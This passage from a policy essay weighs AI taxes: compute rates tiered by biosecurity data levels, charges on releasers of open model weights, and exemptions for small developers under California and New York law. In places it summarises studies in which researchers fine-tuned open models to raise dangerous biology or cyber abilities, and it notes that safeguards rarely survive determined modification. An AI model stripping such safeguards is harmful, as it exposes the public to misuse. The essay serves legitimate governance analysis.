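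In the proposal's example, the same rate produces a tax of $1 billion on ChatGPT and 73 cents on a model that detects skin cancer. Because the proposal targets general AI, it treats genomics and medical imaging as useful work that needs protection from the tax. A government worried about pandemics would want high rates for models trained on some genomic data, and one worried about both pandemics and general AI would have to set high rates for quite different reasons.

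Data is probably a better guide than compute to what a biological model can do. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) predicts that AI tools for biology will keep relying on patterns learned from large biological datasets. Experiments in which developers withheld viral data from training also suggest that the data matters.

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, divide biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, or BDLs, according to how much the data is likely to help a model acquire dangerous abilities:

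- BDL-0 is everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data.
- BDL-1 covers the general make-up of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.
- BDL-2 covers traits such as host range in viruses that could cause pandemics in animals.
- BDL-3 covers traits such as transmissibility and immune evasion in viruses likely to infect people.
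- BDL-4 covers variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the natural forms.

These researchers propose using the levels to control access to data. BDL-0 data would stay open. Users of BDL-1 data would face light checks and logging, and the checks would become stricter at each level. For BDL-3 and BDL-4, approved scientists would run their code inside secure computing environments and could not take the data out. The researchers do not propose using the levels as tax classes, and they might well object to the idea. A tax would let in anyone who pays, including people with bad intentions whom access controls could keep out.

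The levels would still appeal to a tax authority in some ways. Bloomfield and colleagues want an expert board to write objective rules that name viral families, types of data and quantities, so that scientists don't have to argue about what is covered. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would check the classification. A developer could then look up each dataset's level and work out the tax bill in advance.

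The framework applies only to newly created data. A tax on training could also cover older data already on the internet, which it is too late to restrict access to, but someone would first have to classify that data. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu, one of the researchers behind the levels, says developers now have to guess which data to leave out because there is no expert-backed guidance. Without that guidance, tax officials would also have to guess how to classify the data.

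The levels also assume that a model mostly gains abilities close to the content of its data, which may turn out to be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues consider data that links a virus's genes to its behaviour especially important and place it in the upper levels, but they acknowledge that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses thrive. If models learn to infer dangerous traits from ordinary sequences, the framework would need revision, and a tax based on it would charge the lowest rates for some of the most useful data.

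Another option is to classify the finished tool. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia academic, describes a scheme from the biosecurity group NTI|bio with four risk levels. A model that predicts how proteins interact would be in the lowest level, and a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against functional data would be in the highest. This approach considers what the tool does as well as what went into it, but experts would have to assess every model. The scheme is also designed to govern access, not to set tax rates.

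Any of these classifications would make the tax less convenient than one on compute alone, because the tax authority or an auditor would have to find out what data the model was trained on.

### Research during an outbreak

Vaccine developers often need the same data that might help someone make a virus more dangerous. The same academic applies the levels to early 2020 in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Studies of how changes in the coronavirus affected its ability to enter human cells or avoid antibodies would probably have counted as BDL-3 or BDL-4. Scientists shared the first genome openly on January 10, and Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Even a short wait for permission to use data could have delayed the vaccines.

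Bloomfield and colleagues do provide for this. They would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. A companion paper, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), suggests that expert panels could grant such exceptions. The blog post replies that a panel would have to act before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was, and perhaps before the panel had met.

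A tax suits urgent outbreak research somewhat better than a permit does, because a lab can train its model immediately and pay later, and the government can cancel the bill once it is clear that the work concerned an outbreak. A lab with a small budget may still hesitate if it isn't sure the bill will be waived. An automatic rule would help, such as a zero rate for data on any virus that health authorities have reported spreading between people in the past year. That would also lower the tax for someone planning an attack, but a tax is unlikely to deter them anyway.

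### A sample schedule

Suppose the rate starts at $1 per 10^18 FLOP for BDL-0 and rises tenfold at each level. Developers of general models would pay the BDL-0 rate on ordinary text. A developer who mixes several kinds of data would divide the model's training compute among them in proportion to each kind's share of the tokens. This is easy because each token takes about the same amount of compute.

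The table shows the tax on a hypothetical protein model trained with 6 × 10^23 FLOP, the same amount as xTrimoPGLM-100B. The hypothetical model's training data is 2% BDL-1 and 0.1% BDL-4.

| Level | Rate per 10^18 FLOP | Share of training | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | $1 | 97.9% | $587,400 |
| BDL-1 | $10 | 2% | $120,000 |
| BDL-2 | $100 | 0% | $0 |
| BDL-3 | $1,000 | 0% | $0 |
| BDL-4 | $10,000 | 0.1% | $6,000,000 |
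| Total | | 100% | $6,707,400 |

Under a flat tax, this developer would owe $600,000 regardless of the data it used. Under the schedule, 0.1% of the data accounts for nearly 90% of the bill. Replacing that data with BDL-0 data would save almost $6 million, so the developer has a strong reason to leave it out unless the model needs it.

The government could instead charge the whole model at the rate for its most dangerous data, because a small amount of data can change what the entire model can do. But the bill for the same model would be $6 billion, and a single mislabelled file could bankrupt its developer. The same mistake would add much less to the bill if each rate applied only to that data's share of the compute.

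### A multiplier or a fixed charge

Dividing the compute by share can set the tax far too low when the dangerous data comes last. Someone who downloads a model with 40 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens of BDL-4 data uses 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP. At the top rate of $10,000 per 10^18 FLOP, the tax is $24,000. If the expected harm from the resulting model is $10 million, the right rate is about $4.2 million per 10^18 FLOP. At that rate, the hypothetical protein model would owe $2.5 billion for its BDL-4 data alone.

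A government can always set a multiplier on FLOP high enough for one particular model, but the same multiplier is right for a whole class of models only if harm within that class rises roughly in proportion to compute. If the danger comes mainly from training on certain data at all, a model that used a thousand times more FLOP is not a thousand times more dangerous.

A fixed charge for each model trained on the most sensitive data would fit that case better. The total tax would be:

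tax = fixed charge for the data level + rate × training compute

A fixed charge set at the average expected harm has the same form as the best-fit line in the analysis by Jacobsen and colleagues. If ten models use BDL-4 data, and one carries an expected harm of $10 million while the others carry none, the average is $1 million. That is the natural charge for each model if nobody can tell which one is dangerous. A person who fine-tunes a downloaded model on this data would pay enough to notice.

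A fixed charge of $1 million would apply to honest labs too, and few with a $10,000 project like RoseTTAFold could find the money. Under the theory of corrective taxes, a developer who won't pay for the expected harm shouldn't build the model. But the theory assumes that developers collect the benefits of their work. An academic lab that gives away its model collects almost none of them, so it would abandon a model worth $5 million to vaccine researchers to avoid a $1 million charge. A government that introduced the charge would probably have to pay it for the projects it wanted to keep, and would therefore have to choose those projects.

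The tax would also depend little on compute by then. At the base rate of $1, a model the size of RoseTTAFold would owe $1 million for using the data and at most $370 for its FLOP.

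## The case for charging those who release open model weights

A fixed charge on people who fine-tune a downloaded model on dangerous data works only if the government can find those people. It can much more easily find the releaser, the company or university that published the model's weights. The government could therefore charge the releaser in advance for the harm that other people may do with the model.

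### Why a derivative pays so little

By the rule of thumb, a company that trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens uses 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and owes $6.3 million at the illustrative rate of $1 per 10^18 FLOP. If it trains the model in a country without the tax, it owes nothing. If it then publishes the weights, somebody who fine-tunes them on 1 billion tokens owes only the $420 worked out earlier, because the tax on fine-tuning doesn't count the compute used in the original training run.

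Actual costs can be about this low. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* modifying an open genome model for about $760 in a 2026 test. They judge the actual misuse risk to be low. At the chip prices used earlier, the tax on $760 of compute would be about $550.

There are also a great many derivatives. The team behind Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of open models, counts more than 300,000 (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*). Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, puts the number above 170,000 (凤凰网, 2026, *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月*). In biology, Epoch AI found that about one model in five started from an existing one. Almost all derivatives are presumably harmless, and no tax office could inspect them all.

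### The EU's one-third rule

The alternative to charging the releaser is to treat the person who modifies a model as its developer, as EU law does in some cases. The AI Act gives the "provider" of a general-purpose model legal duties, such as documenting the model. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier usually becomes a provider if the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

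The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Under the rule of thumb, the number of parameters cancels out:

(6 × parameters × new tokens) ÷ (6 × parameters × original tokens) = new tokens ÷ original tokens

The rule therefore depends on whether the modifier trained on at least a third as much data as the original developer did. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that threshold is 5 trillion tokens, and training on that many would cost about $2.9 million in compute. The person who fine-tuned it used 1 billion tokens, one five-thousandth of the threshold.

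If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the Commission substitutes a third of a legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for models with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

The rule misses several kinds of derivative that matter for catastrophic risk:

- Nearly all fine-tuned models fall below the line. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says that modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances".
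- Distilled models learn from a stronger model's outputs, and the Commission does not count the compute that went into the stronger model. At least one US state has tried to close this gap.
- Derivatives of biological models mostly fall outside the rule because the original model does too. The Commission's usual test for a general-purpose model requires that it generate language, or images or video from text.
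- A model that somebody modifies and uses in secret has no provider at all, because a provider is someone who places a model on the market.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a family of protein models whose smallest version anyone can download. It concludes that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3, even though the Act names biological sequences among the things to consider when judging systemic risk. The paper puts the smallest version's training compute at about 10^24 FLOP, but this looks like an error. For 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, the rule of thumb gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the Commission's general threshold of 10^23.

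Another approach is to classify modifications by kind instead of by compute. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg that treats minor fine-tuning as insubstantial but removing a model's restrictions as substantial, however little compute it takes. That fits the danger better, but somebody would have to judge each case, and people who modify models for an attack won't submit them.

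The one-third rule could still help divide the tax between releasers and modifiers. The Commission argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change a model's systemic risk. By the same logic, a tax could charge modifiers above the one-third threshold for their own models and charge the releaser for any smaller modifications.

### What a releaser would owe

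The charge would equal the expected harm from all the derivatives that the releaser is responsible for:

charge at release = sum over kinds of derivative of (expected number × probability of harm × size of harm)

The probability is the chance that one derivative of that kind leads to a harm that would not otherwise have happened. The table applies the formula to the 70-billion-parameter model, using only invented numbers.

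| Kind of derivative | Expected number | Probability of harm from each | Size of harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business and hobby models | 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | $1 billion | $1 million |
| Cyber models | 200 | 1 in 100,000 | $20 billion | $40 million |
| Biological models | 20 | 1 in 10 million | $10 trillion | $20 million |
| Total | 10,220 | | | $61 million |

The releaser would owe $61 million, nearly ten times the compute tax on the original training run. If every person who made a derivative paid $420 instead, the government would collect about $4.3 million, almost all of it from the makers of ordinary models. The makers of the cyber and biological models would together pay about $92,000, although their models account for $60 million of expected harm.

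A release charge also rewards precautions that a compute tax does not. If the developer can halve the danger from biological derivatives by leaving some data out of training, it saves $10 million. It can avoid the charge altogether by keeping the weights private and letting customers use the model through its own servers. A developer that expects to gain only $30 million from publishing the weights would probably do that.

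However, small changes in the guesses change the bill enormously. If the probability for each biological derivative is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm in that row becomes $2 billion. Nobody has the evidence to rule out either this figure or the earlier one.

### What a developer can find out before release

OpenAI tried to measure part of this risk before it published its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examines how capable the model could become in biology and cybersecurity if a skilled attacker with millions of dollars for computing modified it. The modified versions were generally less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. They were perhaps slightly better at biology than existing open models, while the modifications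 made little difference in cybersecurity.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group agreed that the model did not reach the High level. The results contributed to the decision to release it.

So a developer can learn something useful about derivatives that don't exist yet. But the study measured ability, which is only one factor in the probability of harm. It didn't estimate how many people would make dangerous derivatives, how likely they were to succeed or what the damage would cost. A tax office could use such results to rank models, but it would still have to guess the dollar amounts.

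Wallace and colleagues also describe several sources of error. They had limited training data and simple tools, so a real attacker might do better. They didn't modify the competing open models in the same way, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. Some scores were uncertain by several percentage points. Attackers' tools will also improve after a release, while the estimate stays the same. Under a release charge, a developer that ran its own tests would have a financial reason to find little danger, so the government would need independent testers.

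OpenAI gave a lot of weight to marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models already make possible. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. A charge based on marginal risk would make every developer prefer to be second, because the first to reach a dangerous ability would pay for all of it, while a developer that released an equally capable model a month later would owe nothing.

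Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if no single release makes a clear difference. In principle, a charge would handle this better than a pass-or-fail test. If each of ten releases adds $6 million of expected harm, a regulator looking for a large jump might approve them all, but a charge on each would collect the full $60 million. However, this would require tests that can detect very small increases in risk, which current tests probably can't do.

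### Packaging fees and bottle deposits

Waste policy already charges companies for the products they put into circulation. Under extended producer responsibility, manufacturers pay for dealing with their products after customers throw them away. Germany introduced it for packaging in 1991, and the EU later applied it to electronics and batteries. It is easier for a government to bill the company that chose a carton's materials than every household that discards one. Some schemes charge less for packaging that is easier to recycle, and a release charge would similarly be lower for a safer model.

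The analogy is weaker on measurement. A packaging company knows how many tonnes it sold, and a city knows what it spends on collection. A releaser publishes one file that others can copy without limit, and even the counts of Qwen derivatives differ by more than 100,000. Waste is also a regular cost, while a catastrophe may never happen or may cost more than any company could pay.

A charge for releasing open model weights could work like a bottle deposit, which a customer pays when buying a drink and gets back by returning the empty bottle. Someone who throws the bottle into a river has in effect already paid the fine, so nobody has to catch them. A releaser could pay the full charge at release and get part of it back if the model's safeguards hold.

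In the example, working safeguards might prevent $30 million of harm, half of the total from cyber and biological derivatives. The government could refund that amount after three years if independent testers with a fixed budget had failed to remove the safeguards. A developer that thought its safeguards had a one-in-five chance of lasting that long would be willing to spend up to $6 million on them.

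The refund has to depend on a test because the releaser cannot show that nobody has misused its model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that developers can no longer observe or trace how people use a model once its weights are public. Current safeguards would seldom earn the refund because they rarely survive determined modification. Most releasers would therefore pay the full charge, which is the right amount for a model without working safeguards.

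A government that does not want to impose a charge could offer only the reward. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) suggests tax credits or grants for developers that test and release open models responsibly. This is politically easier, but a developer that ignores the offer still pays nothing for any harm its models cause.

### The benefits of openness

Open weights also help people who never pay the releaser. According to NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, they let more people and organisations take part in AI research, make the market less dependent on a few large developers, and let users run a model without sharing their data with anyone else. The reasoning that supports a tax on pollution also supports a subsidy for these benefits.

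If publishing the weights brings other people $100 million more in benefits than hosted access would, the developer should receive a $100 million subsidy and pay the $61 million charge, leaving it with $39 million overall. If the government pays the subsidy and collects the charge separately, the developer gains $10 million by halving the biological risk. Exempting open models from the charge might be simpler, but the developer would then gain nothing by making its model safer. Faivre and Cen mention such an exemption as an option for a tax aimed at harms that come from the pursuit of profit.

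Existing law mostly favours openness. The AI Act frees providers of open-source models from some paperwork unless the models pose systemic risk. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) study rules of this kind in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. In their model, a developer chooses how open to be on a scale from 0 to 1 and pays a penalty if it stays below a legal threshold. Its best choice is always one of a few points, including the threshold itself.

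A release charge would probably lead some developers to restrict access just enough to avoid it, for example by giving the weights only to approved researchers. That could be a good compromise for a dangerous biological model, but it would shut out many of the people whom openness is supposed to help.

### Releases that nobody can undo

A developer can't undo the release of a model's weights the way a tax office can correct a tax rate the next year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes open-weight releases as irreversible and notes that new capabilities can be hard to predict. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a defence of openness, also accepts that withdrawing a model may be impossible if dangerous abilities are discovered after its release.

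The government could collect the charge in yearly instalments and revise it as evidence came in. Revising the bills would divide the cost more fairly, but it would influence the decision to release the weights only if the developer expected it. A developer that had gone bankrupt by then would pay nothing.

Because a release cannot be undone, waiting is also valuable, and a charge can reward developers for it. Say a release is worth $120 million to its developer and will cause either $10 million or $200 million of harm, with equal probability. The expected harm is $105 million, so a developer charged this amount gains $15 million by releasing now. Suppose that a year of hosted access would reveal the harm but reduce the value of the release to $110 million. If the harm turns out to be low, the developer releases the model and gains $100 million. If it is high, the developer keeps the weights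 private and gains nothing. Waiting is therefore worth $50 million on average. The developer will wait only if it trusts the government to base the charge on the new evidence.

### Harm that other people cause

Many people would object that the releaser doesn't carry out the attack. The blog post *Responsibility follows control* argues that responsibility should fall on whoever controlled the relevant choice. Model developers control training and release, companies that build products control deployment, and users control deliberate misuse. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* similarly says regulators should focus on how people use AI in particular settings instead of burdening developers of open models.

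But a corrective tax puts a price on decisions that affect the risk, without assigning blame, and the blog post accepts that publishing the weights is such a decision. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish the weights. A person planning an attack, meanwhile, won't report their modified model to the tax authority.

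The objection is stronger against making the releaser the only one who pays. If the releaser had already paid for the harm, a company that builds a careless product on an open model would have no financial reason to improve it. The government would still need to penalize misuse, or hold those who cause damage liable for it, in addition to charging the releaser.

### Releasers in other countries

The most damaging practical objection to charging releasers is that the leading ones are Chinese. According to Zhang, developers downloaded Qwen models more than 3 billion times in the six months to August 2026, more than four times the combined total for Google's and Meta's open models. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) describes Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, as the world's largest open model. Truth on the Market's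 *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that even sceptics rated an earlier version, Kimi K3, about equal to the best publicly available models of early 2026.

A charge that only US developers paid might stop some US releases without preventing much harm. If it stopped the release in the example, but people still made 80% of the dangerous derivatives using a Chinese model, it would prevent $12.2 million of expected harm instead of $61 million. The delay might also be short, since the same Hugging Face report found that leading open models match the best closed models' scores on some tests two to five months later.

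The EU claims authority over foreign releasers. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that uploads a general-purpose model to a public website for download in the EU has placed it on the EU market, wherever it is based, and the company rather than the website is the provider. Foreign providers normally have to appoint a representative in the EU, but those with qualifying open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. A release charge would probably have to drop that exemption, because the tax office would otherwise have nobody in Europe to bill.

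A release charge would be hard to collect from foreign developers. A government could tax a Chinese company's sales of cloud services to local customers, or block those sales until the company paid. This might influence a company that earns a lot in Europe or the United States, but it would have little effect on one that sells nothing there. A government could also charge websites that host the weights, but people could download the same files from a site in another country. If the United States and the EU acted alone, the charge would fall mostly on their own developers.

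### Releases that bring in no revenue

A free download earns nothing directly. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, a fully open developer gives up licence fees and gains mainly reputation. But many companies can earn money from open models in other ways. The Chinese version of the People's Daily article, *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), lists cloud hosting, AI agent platforms and fine-tuning for customers. A company with a large cloud business could pay a release charge from that income, and would publish the weights if the extra business was worth more than the charge.

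Universities and nonprofits often have no such business, but they could still give people access without publishing the weights. The developer of ESM3 offers the smallest version for download but keeps the two larger ones on its own servers, where it can filter requests for safety. A university lab may lack the money to run a service like that, but the government could pay for it. Renting eight chips all year at $2 an hour each would cost about $140,000, far less than a release charge of $10 million.

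## The case for exempting small developers, and the case against

Paying for a university's servers helps one group of small developers. A de minimis exemption, which frees anyone below a set size from the tax, would help all of them with much less work. The government could measure size by a model's training compute or by its developer's revenue.

### The cost of taxing small developers

A tax office has to register taxpayers, check returns and pursue people who don't file, and taxpayers have to keep records and fill in forms. Suppose this work costs $2,000 a year for each small developer. At the illustrative rate of $1 per 10^18 FLOP, a single frontier run would bring in $1 billion. If a thousand labs each trained a model the size of RoseTTAFold, they would together owe at most $370,000, and the administration and paperwork would cost $2 million.

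Paperwork is also a greater burden for small organisations, because much of it takes the same time regardless of the size of the tax bill. Bradford's review of research on regulatory costs, *Does Size Matter?*, found economies of scale in compliance, particularly for rules with fixed costs. Many of the affected organisations would be university labs, which build a large share of biological models and have no customers to pass the tax on to.

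Most small models are probably harmless, and some are useful because they are small. Kembery's Cambridge dissertation, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024), points out that small models are cheap to run and can work on a person's own device.

Faivre and Cen partly answer the concern about cost by arguing that firms already know how to file taxes, so even small ones can often meet a new tax obligation without hiring a compliance team. This argument is more convincing for a start-up with an accountant than for a student who fine-tunes a model at home.

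### The models an exemption leaves out

The objection to a compute exemption is that it exempts the very models that worry people who doubt the tax, and a fixed limit would exempt more capable ones each year as training became more efficient. A revenue exemption has a similar problem, because many biological models come from labs that give them away. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a related complaint when he vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he said the bill would apply strict standards based on model size without properly considering whether the systems operated in high-risk settings.

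Other ways of disciplining small developers are also weaker. In *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (2017 working paper, published in a journal in 2019), Kaplow notes that fines and lawsuits work less well against small firms, which may be unable to pay. Economists often give this as a reason to regulate before harm occurs, yet the firms it applies to most are often exempt.

These objections matter little under a plain compute tax. The exemption would cut RoseTTAFold's tax from $370 to zero, and neither amount would affect what its developers did. The objections become serious if the government adds a charge large enough to influence small developers, such as the fixed charge for using dangerous data or the charge for releasing open weights. An exemption that also covered those charges would remove most of their value.

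### How firms respond to a threshold

A common rule of thumb is to exempt taxpayers when administering and complying with the tax would cost more than the harm it would prevent. Revenue doesn't count as a benefit, because the government gains only what the taxpayer loses. If a $370 tax has a one-in-a-million chance of stopping a model expected to do $10 million of harm, it prevents $10 of harm on average, which doesn't justify $2,000 of paperwork.

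Kaplow shows that this rule is incomplete because firms change their behaviour to qualify for the exemption. In the model, a regulation makes each unit of output less harmful but applies only to firms that produce more than a threshold amount. The most productive firms stay above the threshold and comply. Somewhat less productive firms cut their output to the threshold to escape the regulation, and the least productive would produce less than the threshold anyway.

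When a firm shrinks to qualify, the total harm can rise or fall:

change in harm = (harm per exempt unit × threshold output) − (harm per regulated unit × former output)

Say a regulated factory makes 100 units that do $2 of harm each, for a total of $200. If it cuts production to 50 exempt units that do $3 of harm each, the total falls to $150. If each exempt unit does $5 of harm, the total rises to $250.

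Higher compliance costs don't necessarily justify a higher threshold in this model. A firm that is only just willing to shrink to stay exempt saves its compliance costs but gives up an equal amount of profit. A regulation can do good even when no firm is subject to it, if the largest firms cut their harmful output to avoid it.

A compute tax works differently, because paying it doesn't make a FLOP any safer and the payment is a transfer. Suppose the tax is $1 per 10^18 FLOP, equal to the harm from that compute. Runs of up to 10^24 FLOP are exempt, and developers of larger runs pay for every FLOP. This creates a notch, a point where a little more compute makes the bill jump, here from nothing to $1 million. A developer can earn $5 million before tax from a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or $2 million from a run of 10^24. The tax on the large run is $3 million, so the developer keeps $2 million either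 way. But after subtracting the harm, the large run is worth $2 million to society and the small one only $1 million, so society loses $1 million if the developer shrinks the run to qualify for the exemption.

The government can avoid this by leaving the first 10^24 FLOP of every run untaxed. The tax on the large run then falls to $2 million, and the developer earns $1 million more by choosing the large run. This allowance costs the government $1 million for each large run, which is 0.1% of the tax on a run of 10^27 FLOP.

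*Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity* (Oumarou, 2024) found that firms respond to size limits for emissions in California. But if an AI model is dangerous because of its training data, a developer can cut its training compute to the limit without making it any safer.

### A thousand small models

Imagine 1,000 small models, each trained with 10^22 FLOP. Ten of them carry an expected harm of $10 million each, and the other 990 are harmless. Each developer would owe $10,000 under the plain tax. A full return, including the audit, costs the developer and the government $10,000 between them. (All these numbers are invented.)

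Without an exemption, the paperwork costs $10 million, and a $10,000 bill probably stops none of the dangerous models. A size exemption saves the $10 million but does not reduce the $100 million of expected harm. No compute threshold can separate the ten dangerous models from the 990 legitimate ones, because they all used the same amount of compute. In practice, harmful and legitimate models may also overlap in compute.

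Suppose instead that a developer loses the exemption if its model has a risk marker, such as training on data from the two highest Biosecurity Data Levels. Eight of the dangerous models and 40 of the harmless ones have the marker. All 1,000 developers sign a short declaration that costs $200 each, and the 48 whose models have the marker also file full returns. The average expected harm from these 48 models is about $1.67 million ($80 million ÷ 48), so the government charges each developer that amount. Half of the 48, including four with dangerous models, drop the data or the model instead of paying, and each gives up $500,000 of benefits.

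| Rule | Full returns | Paperwork | Harm prevented | Benefits lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption, plain tax | 1,000 | $10 million | $0 | $0 | −$10 million |
| Size exemption | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Exemption lost with marker, plain tax | 48 | $0.7 million | $0 | $0 | −$0.7 million |
| Exemption lost with marker, $1.67 million charge | 48 | $0.7 million | $40 million | $12 million | $27.3 million |

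The marker helps only if it is fairly accurate and losing the exemption leads to a large charge. If 400 harmless models had the marker instead of 40, the average expected harm per marked model would fall to about $196,000, and a charge of that size would change far fewer decisions. The two dangerous models without the marker would pay nothing in either case.

### The thresholds in California and New York

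Two state AI safety laws, neither of them a tax, show how legislators have defined a small developer. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, though the state opened its registration site in November 2026.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. She had objected that the bill imposed broad duties on large models without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought the bill's thresholds into line with California's.

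| | SB 53 | RAISE as first signed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | More than 10^26 operations |
| Size of developer | Revenue above $500 million the year before, including affiliates | More than $100 million spent on compute in total and $5 million on one frontier model | Same as SB 53 |
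| Distilled models | No separate rule | Included if compute cost more than $5 million | No separate rule |

The main duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk, apply only to larger developers. A smaller company that trains a model above the compute threshold still has some duties, including reporting serious safety incidents. Outside analysts estimated in October 2025 that only a few models exceeded the threshold (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

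New York's original law covered smaller models trained on a frontier model, or on its outputs, to gain similar abilities, according to a client alert on JD Supra. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that amendments removed this distillation clause and the dollar threshold for frontier models. The law now covers a distilled model only if it passes 10^26 operations, like any other model. The EU's AI Act goes a little further, because it counts the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes.

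Both state laws count the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or other major changes that the developer makes. But the enacted text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of compute to train the model. A person who downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it with little compute therefore seems to fall outside the definition. The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have treated a covered model as a new one if somebody fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

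Both laws also cover only foundation models, which must have broad training data, general outputs and a wide range of uses. They would probably not cover a biological model that only designs proteins, however much compute it used.

California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation. The law also requires a yearly review of its definitions, but the review is meant to keep them focused on the frontier and on well-funded developers.

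### The same thresholds in a tax

A tax that copied SB 53's main test would exempt a developer if either its model or its revenue was small. The next table compares this rule with exemptions based on compute alone or revenue alone, using the illustrative rate and leaving out the foundation-model test. The 70-billion-parameter model is the invented open-weight model from the previous section.

| Model and developer | Exempt below 10^26 FLOP | Exempt below $500 million revenue | Exempt below either limit |
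|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, large company | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Frontier model, start-up with few sales | $1 billion | $0 | $0 |
| 70-billion-parameter model, large company | $0 | $6.3 million | $0 |
| AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind | $0 | Under $100,000 | $0 |
| Evo 2, Arc Institute | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Revenue is a poor test for a start-up that has raised billions from investors but has barely begun selling. Revenue works better as a test for regulation, where expertise and staff matter. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models, partly because rules based on training compute may soon be out of date.

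A tax would also create a much larger notch than SB 53 does. Under SB 53, a large company that trains its first model above 10^26 FLOP has to publish documents and report incidents. Under a tax with the same threshold, it would owe $100 million. A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP could cut it to 10^26 and save $120 million in tax and $28 million in compute.

New York's original distillation clause would have closed only part of the gap. Its threshold was $5 million, which buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP at the chip prices used earlier. The tax would have applied to a company that spent heavily on copying a frontier model, but not to someone who distilled dangerous skills into a small cyber model for $6,700.

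### Filing a return and paying nothing

A government could exempt small developers from paying the tax but still require them to file a short return. The return might give the developer's name, the training compute, the kind of data, any parent model and whether the weights are public. The tax office could then count small models and see whether the tax is pushing developers towards them.

The closest precedent is in the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which requires large frontier developers to file a statement every two years naming their main owners and a contact person, and to share the cost of running the office that administers the law. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of up to $1,000 a day. But these rules apply to the largest developers, which are the easiest to find.

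Requiring every developer to file would be expensive. At $200 a return, the paperwork for Qwen's 300,000 derivatives alone would cost $60 million. A narrower rule could require returns only for models trained on listed biological data, built mainly to find software weaknesses, or released above a modest size. Under any of these rules, the tax office would mostly learn about honest developers whose models other people might misuse, and it would have to keep the details of the most dangerous models secret.

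### Adding up related runs

An exemption needs aggregation rules, which treat connected companies or training runs as one. Without them, developers will split their work to stay below the limit. The state laws contain some of these rules. They count affiliates' revenue, so a large company can't avoid the law by moving its model to a subsidiary with no sales. They also add later training to the original run, so a developer can't use 8 × 10^25 FLOP, pause, and exclude another 8 × 10^25 by calling it fine-tuning. New York's definition of a person includes a group acting together.

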